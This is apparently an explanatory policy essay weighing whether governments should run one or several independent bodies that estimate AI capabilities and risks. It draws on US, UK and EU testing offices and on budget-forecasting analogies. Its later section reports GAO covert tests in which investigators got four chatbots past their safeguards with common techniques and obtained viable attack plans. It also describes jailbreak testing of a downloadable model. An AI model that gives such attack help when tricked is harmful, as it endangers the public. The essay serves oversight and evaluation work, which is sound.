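# Should governments maintain competing independent estimates of AI capabilities and risks?

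## What governments estimate about AI, and which bodies do it

Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to test advanced AI models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Officials use the findings to decide which AI software to buy, which computer networks to defend first, and whether to ask a company to hold back a product. The US administration has required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

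A government can assign the judgements behind such decisions to a single office, to several offices that check one another, or to people outside government. Finance ministries and legislatures have long faced this choice over budget forecasts, and intelligence agencies have faced it over foreign weapons. They have settled it in different ways.

An estimate of AI capabilities or risks can be a test score, a prediction or a judgement of danger.

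A measured capability is a score on a test. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published test results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed copy of the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

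A forecast is a judgement of when a capability will arrive. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. Using that four-month gap to predict when a downloadable model will match Mythos Preview is a forecast, and it assumes that the gap will hold. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, made a less precise forecast, writing that China "may be closer to developing its own Mythos" than many American policymakers hope (quoted in Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

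A risk estimate states how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, such as the probability that criminals using GLM-5.2 will shut down a hospital's network within a year, and how long the shutdown would last. It depends on the model's test score, but also on how many such criminals there are, how quickly hospitals repair their software, and whether the model refuses to help. Two offices could therefore accept the same 21.4% score and still disagree completely about the risk to hospitals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten attack-building tasks, but did not estimate the harm, which was outside the report's stated scope.

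### How testers make an evaluation

Even producing the test score takes a good deal of judgement. The GLM-5.2 report is a useful example because CAISI's staff recorded so many of their choices.

Testers first need access to the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran them on its own servers, so it needed no permission from Z.ai. It reached the American models through online services. For Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it used versions that the public cannot get, without the outer layer of safeguards. CAISI chose to run a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and it checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

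Estimates also depend on which tasks the evaluator picks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of 489 real software problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about 6 points. The gap was about 36 points on PortBench, a private test built by CAISI's staff in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. One possible reason for the difference is contamination, where public tasks and their solutions end up in training data and a model can then do well partly from memory. CAISI relied on PortBench, which it called uncontaminated, when it disputed Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 sits roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the tests also involve different tasks, and a model might simply be worse at translating programs than at repairing them. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench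 to determine which explanation is right.

People outside government also write some of the tasks. The data company Scale AI built a chemistry-risk test called DualChem in partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. Its staff attribute this to differences in prompts, in scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task) and in how much text the model may produce. More effort might always have produced a better result, so it is safer to treat a capability score as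 a lower bound on what the model can do.

Scoring often involves judgment. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for each of 41 software flaws, for results ranging from crashing the program to taking control of it, so GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% does not mean that it broke into one target in five. Another AI model marked the answers to a set of science questions. When CAISI tested safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing), it measured both how often GLM-5.2 complied with hacking requests and how much relevant detail it gave. The most effective jailbreak tended to reduce the detail. The biology safeguards test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer can score as high as a correct one.

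The last step is to draw conclusions about the world from the test results, and part of this is ordinary statistics. ExecutiveGov reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department laboratory that houses the centre, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method also used in school exams, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On CAISI's scale, a lead of $d$ points multiplies the odds of solving a task by $10^{d/400}$. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or a success rate of about 91%.

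The rest of the inference, from benchmark results to real attacks, requires expert judgement. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and the patch that fixes it, whereas a real attacker may have to find the flaw and then get past defenders who respond. People who know about attacks can reasonably disagree about how much those missing steps matter. The centre has begun work on part of the problem with a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more people can achieve with a model's help, and SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, written by the centre's staff, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

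### The official estimators in December 2026

The centre that tested GLM-5.2 began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, specifically through cyberattacks, biosecurity risks and chemical weapons. It assesses both American and foreign systems. CAISSI is also the industry's main point of contact in government and, oddly for a body that produces measurements, is expected to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

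CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The small budget probably limits elicitation most, because more staff time and computing can keep raising a model's score. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It now publishes a narrower range of work. In June, the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing reports on leading models' capabilities, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), though it published assessments of two Chinese models in July and still publishes guidance on methods.

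The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, recently began running classified tests of AI models' hacking ability under the executive order described below. Its deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department and tests models by agreement with their developers. Its budget is about $80 million a year, if CAISI's $10 million is an eighth of it. UK AISI publishes findings, sometimes jointly with the Americans. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, covers another Chinese model.

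The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, while the British and American testers can only request it. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, connects these institutes and others. Its members do the testing. In its third joint exercise, for example, three members, including the AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests on AI agents (models that plan and use tools by themselves), according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

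### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order that brought in the NSA, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting White House and other officials.

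A developer who joins can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model. The government and the developer choose those partners together. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Section 3 of the order rules out reading it as a licensing or preclearance requirement, so officials cannot use the order to block a release, whatever they find in those 30 days.

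The order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also covers only hacking. CAISI still assesses biological and chemical capabilities, using unclassified tests.

Officials finished the framework on time, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. They told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, so others in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing would know too little to sign up, Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). In the autumn, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according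 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The United States therefore has two official bodies that estimate AI models' hacking ability, but they hardly compete. One works in secret, so nobody outside government can compare their results.

### What "independent" can mean

Nearly everyone in this debate wants independent estimates, and they often mean different things by it.

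The most familiar sense of independence is independence from the developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, but it used two benchmarks created by OpenAI, SWE-Bench Verified and the science questions, and OpenAI's own model was in the comparison. Testers depend even more on the developer when a model is unreleased.

An estimator can also be independent of the executive, meaning the president or ministers whose policies its findings might embarrass. CAISSI is weak in this respect because the administration plans to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A body that answers to a legislature would be more independent of the executive.

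Estimators' independence from one another gets less attention, but it matters a great deal for any scheme that relies on comparing their estimates. CAISI ran its version of ExploitBench on Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI created. Sharing tools saves money and makes scores easier to compare. But a fault in the software could skew both institutes' results in the same direction, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

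In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch an error. Liu proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent. The proposal therefore does more to make assessments independent of industry than of the executive.

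Governments have four broad arrangements to choose from:

- One official estimator. A single office holds the access, the staff and the budget, and the rest of government uses its figure. For general-purpose models the EU comes closest to this.
- Rival official estimators. Two or more offices judge the same models separately, and decision-makers see where they differ.
- Several estimators and one agreed figure. The offices work separately at first, then settle on a common number for government to use. In budgeting this is a consensus forecast.
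- Outside evaluators. Companies, nonprofits or universities do the testing, and the government pays them, accredits them or simply reads their reports.

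## The case for one official estimator

The main reason to put all of a government's testers in one office is that few people can test an advanced AI model well, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Most federal salaries in the United States stop at $195,200 a year, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, a think tank close to President Trump, counted only 20 to 30 full-time employees at CAISI. Two offices would recruit from the same small pool, and both might end up too small to do the job.

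The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a basic version of CAISI, able to run its core tests on new American and foreign models, would cost $26 million a year. A version that could do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan. On these figures, a government with $40 million to spend could fund one basic office, but splitting the money evenly between two would leave each $6 million short.

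The argument weakens as the budget grows, since $84 million would pay for three basic offices. The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of its budget as Britain does. That would easily pay for two strong offices, but no current American proposal comes close to that sum.

A second office would mostly duplicate the work of building tests. The $84 million version of CAISI includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, but only $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. A second office could borrow the first one's tests, but that would make its results less independent.

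Ordinary computing power accounts for only about $6 million of the $84 million. Computers cleared for classified work are much harder to get. In 2025, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified use. The America First Policy Institute reports that the command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much computing power on classified networks. Commercial data centres had tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips.

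### Secrets and convenient figures

An office that tests unreleased models holds things worth stealing, including the means of accessing the models, the attack methods its staff discover, and private test questions, which a leak could contaminate. If each office has an independent probability $p$ of a serious leak in a given year, the probability that at least one of $n$ offices leaks is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 5%, for example, a second office would raise the risk from 5% to almost 10%. A developer that gives access voluntarily might well refuse the second office because of this added risk.

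That calculation probably overstates the danger, because it treats the second office as a full copy of the first. CAISI reached the American models through online services and did not hold their weights, so a leak there could not have released the models. A second office with its own tests would also not need to hold the first office's questions.

Rival estimates also let people choose the one that suits them. Scholars of international relations call a similar practice forum shopping, in which states or companies take an issue to whichever body will treat them most favourably. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives examples from international governance in general. Rich countries resisted one UN body's attempts to deal with intellectual property and pushed the issue to a second organisation, then to the World Trade Organization, over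 the protests of developing countries. Leading AI companies sent representatives to an expert group at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, but seemed to give UN meetings a lower priority.

If one country had two official estimators, a developer could give the friendlier office earlier access, and a minister could quote whichever risk estimate was lower. Suppose both offices make unbiased estimates of the same risk, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging the two estimates would cut the root-mean-square error from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71\sigma$. If the minister always quotes the lower figure instead, the estimate is too low by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, about $0.56\sigma$, and the root-mean-square error is still $\sigma$, so the second office adds bias without improving accuracy. Opponents can reply with the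 higher figure, but the public then hears two numbers and has little basis for choosing between them.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility as a model

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a single official estimator that ministers do not run. Before 2010, the Treasury made the official economic and fiscal forecasts, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, had the last word on them. The minister who wanted to spend money could therefore also decide how much the forecast would show. Treasury forecasts of borrowing had often been too optimistic in the previous decade. George Osborne, who became Chancellor in May 2010, argued that earlier chancellors had been tempted into adjusting the figures, and he set up the OBR within a week of taking office.

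Parliament gave the OBR a legal basis in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011. The OBR must report on whether the public finances are sustainable, produce at least two forecasts a year, and judge whether the government is meeting its own fiscal targets. It must work objectively, transparently and impartially, and it has a right to any government information it reasonably needs. Its forecasts must assume the government's current policies, and the law forbids it to study alternatives, which keeps it out of arguments about what the policies should be.

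Three people are responsible for the forecasts. The Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss them.

The OBR also publishes a report each year on its own errors. Its staff compare past forecasts with what happened and work out how much of the gap came from policies that ministers announced after the forecast, how much from the economy growing faster or slower than expected, and how much from misjudging the tax a given economy would yield. This makes the office fairly easy to hold to account, because it has a single record and cannot point to a rival's figure.

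Responsibility was also clear in November 2025, when the OBR's budget forecast became accessible online before the Chancellor had delivered the budget. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. (A single office can evidently leak too.)

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. ABC News reported that the administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST is now also acting director. The Commerce Secretary also invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, according to Reuters. With that many people in charge, it is hard to know who should be held responsible for a bad estimate.

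Even a well-designed copy of the OBR would have a harder job in AI. The OBR's monopoly covers only the official figure. Banks, universities and the Bank of England make their own forecasts, largely from public data, and the government may reject the OBR's forecast if it explains why to Parliament. Ministers can also bypass the OBR, as they did in the 2022 mini-budget. An AI office's monopoly would be much closer to complete, because outsiders who want to check an estimate of an unreleased model often have neither the model nor the tests.

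Errors in AI risk forecasts would also be harder to score than errors in growth forecasts, which can be checked against actual growth a year or two later. If an AI office warns of attacks on hospitals, the hospitals repair their software and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented the attack. Capability forecasts are easier to check. An office can publish its predicted date for a downloadable model to match Mythos Preview and later report how far off it was.

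### Proposals to build up the American centre

Most current American proposals would strengthen the existing centre by concentrating money and staff there, though none of them contains an explicit argument against a rival office.

The Institute for Progress wrote its proposal after the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The institute says the government was caught unprepared. The White House hurriedly put together a task force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks later. The institute proposes closing CAISI's funding gap with larger appropriations, money from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and a new foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work.

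The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to write CAISI into law, partly so that future administrations cannot redirect it. It also wants legal authority for a second "hub" of AI foresight, the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which studies how adversaries use new technology as a weapon. Both would forecast foreign AI, though probably only CAISI would test models. The institute would also make CAISI a "front door" for companies seeking government help, including deregulation. The OBR has no comparable duty to help the people whose affairs it forecasts.

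Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, the bill would establish CAISI in law, authorise $100 million a year for 2027–2029 (which Congress would still have to appropriate), and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. CAISI would also license outside auditors of AI developers. A separate provision would require the Commerce Secretary to prevent a new testing programme from duplicating existing work at the Energy Department and in the private sector.

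The draft includes few of the OBR's safeguards. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, and the summary mentions no committee of Congress that would have to approve the appointment. The draft would require something close to the OBR's error reports from the Labor Department, but the summary lists no such duty for CAISI. The Labor Department would have to forecast employment in jobs sensitive to AI, periodically evaluate the accuracy of its forecasts, and keep a public archive of forecasts and scores.

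Congress has since taken up parts of the draft's agenda in separate bills. In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for an Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount. In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits, incident reports and risk assessments by developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills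 that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

| Annual funding for the US centre, actual or proposed | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, including the loan (Institute for Progress) | about $15 million |
| House Science Committee bill (Roll Call) | $20 million |
| Basic version (Institute for Progress) | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 (Institute for Progress) | $27 million |
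| Proposal of the America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million |
| Fully equipped version (Institute for Progress) | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act draft (Office of Rep. Obernolte) | $100 million |

The committee's $20 million would not pay for even the basic version. If Congress settles on a similar figure, the scale argument against a second office is very strong.

Cihon and colleagues offer some lessons for building such an office, although they draw them from bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization. They agree that centralising saves money, since separate organisations have to hire the same scarce machine-learning experts, but they think design matters more than the degree of centralisation. A central body needs a manageable set of duties. The America First Policy Institute counts fifteen tasks for CAISI from the administration's AI Action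 Plan and six more from the Commerce Secretary, which is a lot for 20 to 30 people.

A central body must also be able to change. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed one can survive for years and block better efforts, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". Their remedies include periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Cato Institute noted that the draft Great American AI Act has a sunset clause covering CAISI's establishment. The clause would force Congress to review the office, but it would also let a hostile majority get rid of an office with unwelcome findings by letting the law expire.

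The evidence on capture is mixed. A single body is cheaper to lobby because there is only one place to apply pressure, but having several bodies can favor the most powerful companies, which can afford to send people to all of them while smaller groups cannot.

### One office's blind spot

The main objection to a single office is that the rest of the government repeats its mistakes. Suppose CAISI's testers use a poor prompt, or leave out a tool that real attackers have. The model gets a low score, and every department that relies on the score underrates it. Similarly, if the office's biologists all doubt that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, no official risk estimate will reflect the opposite view.

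Supporters of a single office can reply that reviewers inside it could find such mistakes. The director could give a second team the same model, its own computing budget and the job of beating the first team's score. The report would include both results. This would cost less than a second office, and no other agency would have to hold the secrets. Outsiders can also help. British law requires an external review of the OBR at least every five years, and the Institute for Progress sets aside money in its CAISI budget for contracts with outside experts.

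Internal reviewers would probably catch a bad prompt or a broken scoring program, because rerunning the test would expose the error. They would be less likely to catch a mistaken belief that the whole office shares, since they were hired by the same managers and read the same evidence as their colleagues. They also need protection from a director who would rather not publish a disagreement.

An office may find an error and still not correct it. The OBR reported year after year that productivity had grown more slowly than it had forecast, but it did not make a large cut to its productivity forecast until 2017. However, most other forecasters were making the same mistake, so a rival office might have made it too.

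## The case for rival official estimators

A second office with different managers and staff is more likely than internal reviewers to catch a mistaken belief that everyone in the first office shares. Political scientists have debated the value of this kind of duplication since the 1960s.

Martin Landau began the argument in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He had been on an airliner with a faulty rudder, which the pilot landed by relying on other features of the plane. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this redundancy. Government reformers of the time wanted to remove such overlap. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, tried to replace overlapping weapons projects, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, with a single best design, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become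 highly reliable* (2022). In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau objected that nobody could detect an error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts".

Jonathan Bendor developed the idea in *Parallel Systems* (1985). The blog Farnam Street reproduces his example of a car with two brake circuits, either of which can stop the car. If each circuit fails independently with probability $p$, both fail with probability $p^2$.

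An AI office can miss a dangerous capability or raise a false alarm about a harmless model. Suppose an office has a 20% chance of the first error and a 10% chance of the second, and a government adds another office with the same error rates and independent errors. The benefit depends on what the government does when the offices disagree.

| Rule for acting | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of acting against a harmless one |
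|---|---|---|
| One office | 20% | 10% |
| Two offices, act if either raises the alarm | 4% | 19% |
| Two offices, act only if both do | 36% | 1% |

A government that sets up a rival office and then waits for both to agree before acting will miss more dangerous models than it did with one office. Larry Heimann made a similar point about NASA in a 1993 article on the Challenger disaster.

The 4% figure also holds only if the offices' mistakes are unrelated. If the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss with probability $p^2+\rho p(1-p)$. With $\rho = 0.5$ that is 12%, which is still better than 20%, but the improvement is much smaller. Offices that use the same testing software, public benchmarks and advisers could easily have correlated errors.

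### When a second office makes things worse

In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled a political superior who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own effort and may want a different policy from their superior's. Ting found that duplication can help when the agencies' aims conflict with the superior's, and helps less when even one agency already wants roughly what the superior wants. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each leaves the work to the others.

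In the example above, one office working alone catches 80% of dangerous capabilities. Two offices that each slack off still catch more than that together, as long as each catches more than $1-\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 55%. If both drop to 50%, together they catch only 75%.

The offices are most likely to shirk when they share the credit and the blame. A joint report, such as the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, probably creates more temptation to shirk than two separate reports would. An office that publishes under its own name has more reason to be thorough, because its rival might find what it missed. But this works only if somebody compares the reports, which is difficult when one of the offices works in secret.

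Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra safeguard can cause the failure it was meant to prevent. In 1966, a metal plate added for safety at the Fermi reactor near Detroit broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Sagan was writing about plans to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Each new guard is also another person who could steal nuclear material. He also warned that people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

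Giving a second office access to an unreleased AI model adds another place from which it could leak, and a minister might approve a model for use in hospitals more readily because two offices had passed it. There is little risk of a leak if the second office tests only products already on sale, or reviews another office's evidence without access to the model. Overconfidence is harder to avoid, and it does the most damage when the offices have used the same tests, because the second pass then adds little information.

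### Separate masters

Governments sometimes hide their failures, and for that problem the number of estimating offices matters less than whom they work for.

In the early 1970s, President Nixon was refusing to spend billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated, and the main source of budget figures was his own Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which restricted the president's power to withhold money and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Kurt Couchman of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity told a House committee that CBO has substantially reduced Congress's dependence on information from the executive (Couchman 2025, *Further opportunities for the Congressional Budget Office to support Congress*).

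The Office of Management and Budget puts together the president's annual budget. It projects what revenue, spending and the deficit would be if Congress adopted the president's proposals, using the administration's own economic assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office projects the budget mainly by assuming that current laws stay as they are. It also estimates the cost of bills that committees have approved and publishes its own analysis of the president's budget, but it makes no recommendations.

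The president picks OMB's director and can dismiss him at any time. An optimistic forecast makes the president's plans look affordable, so the director has a reason to prefer one. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint CBO's director for a four-year term, and either chamber can vote to remove him. Control of Congress passes between the parties, so a director who shades the figures for today's majority may have to answer to its opponents in two years. In 1977, for example, when Democrats held the White House and both chambers, CBO reported that President Carter's energy plan would probably save less energy than the administration had claimed.

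Congress only needs a figure that the president's staff did not produce, so CBO does not have to forecast better than they do. It does need information, and the 1974 act lets its director request data from executive agencies. A congressional AI office would need similar authority to request test results and unreleased models, which developers now share with the executive branch by agreement.

Official estimates can differ because of the methods used, as well as because the offices producing them answer to different people. CBO calculates the cost of federal loan programmes in two ways. According to Couchman, the method that the law requires for official estimates gives an annual subsidy of $2.4 billion, and a method based on market values gives $65.2 billion. A single AI office could likewise publish two scores for a model's hacking ability, one using the developer's prompts and the other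 using its own prompts. A rival office is more valuable when the first office has an embarrassing figure and is reluctant to publish it.

### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George made a related argument about foreign policy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He thought that presidents make better decisions when they hear well-prepared advocates of competing options than when their advisers settle on one recommendation beforehand. In his view, this works only if the competing agencies have roughly comparable staff, information and bargaining power, there is time for debate, and the president takes part. George wanted a senior aide to act as custodian of the process and strengthen any side that was too weak to make its case.

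CAISSI and the NSA are far from meeting those conditions. The NSA has vastly more money and classified evidence, and it makes the final decision on which models count as covered. If CAISSI's staff thought the NSA had underrated a model, they might not be allowed to see the results they wanted to dispute. Both bodies also answer to the president.

The two bodies are not close duplicates either. Both test hacking ability, but CAISSI also covers biology and chemistry. Blanken and Lepore's *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* distinguishes "true redundancy" from other arrangements that look wasteful, including "mission overlap", which seems to fit this case better.

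Applying multiple advocacy to estimates also carries a risk, because George's advocates were arguing for policies. An office that exists partly to promote the AI industry has a reason to find low risks, and one that defends military networks has a reason to find high ones. Averaging two slanted figures gives a sensible answer only if the slants cancel. CBO avoids much of this problem by not making policy recommendations. CAISI's duty to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad would be a poor model for an estimating office.

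### A second assessor for the NSA

The NSA's director both sets the hacking threshold and applies it. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres act as outside checkers, which avoids creating a new agency. Besides Lincoln Laboratory, Liu suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, staff with experience of AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the Defense Department. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks these advantages keep both manageable. Some industry officials would probably disagree, since they wanted to give the government only 14 days with a model.

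Liu takes the division of labour from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud-computing services. Independent assessors examine a service, and federal agencies decide whether to authorise it. Under Liu's plan, cleared agencies would likewise make the final decisions about AI models.

This would probably work well against honest mistakes. A team at Carnegie Mellon could find that the NSA's testers had given a model too little time or too few tools, and the NSA would have good reason to want to know. It would offer much less protection if the NSA or the White House wanted to keep a finding quiet, because the NSA could overrule the criticism. The NSA even sponsors one of the suggested centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Requiring the assessor to send its full report to the congressional intelligence committees would help, and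 the contents could stay secret.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Congress already has one body that has tested AI models without asking the executive or the developers: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released in November 2026, examined whether ordinary chatbots would help someone plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had requested the study.

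After consulting experts, GAO's investigators chose two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They selected the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. In spring 2026 they prompted the chatbots without telling the developers. They then checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

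Each of the four platforms took under 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them all with common techniques. The plans contained errors, though. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets.

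Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four developers said they had made improvements since. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can extract harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classified about a third of the responses as benign, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

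Anthropic has a point about comparisons. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) noted that the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. The platforms also faced different scenarios. Four single runs cannot rank the models or show how often an attacker would succeed, but they do show that the safeguards of all four could fail against well-known tricks.

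The tests are weaker evidence about risk. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, and said the chatbots helped by combining it within hours "rather than weeks or months". But nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the tests did not measure how much time the chatbots saved. The study also does not show how many people would try such a thing, or how many would be caught while buying the materials.

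Even so, GAO added to CAISI's work by testing the products that the public could use, whereas CAISI had tested several American models without their outer safeguards. GAO was also free to publish in November because it works for Congress, while the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. That is the best recent American evidence for having official estimators answer to different branches of government, although it doesn't show that CAISI was withholding similar findings.

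An estimator that answers to Congress is also subject to politics. Hassan, an opposition senator, chose the question for GAO, and it was likely to produce an alarming answer. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised early hearings on AI risks. A Republican chair could just as legitimately ask GAO how often safeguards block harmless requests, and the two studies together would be more informative than either alone.

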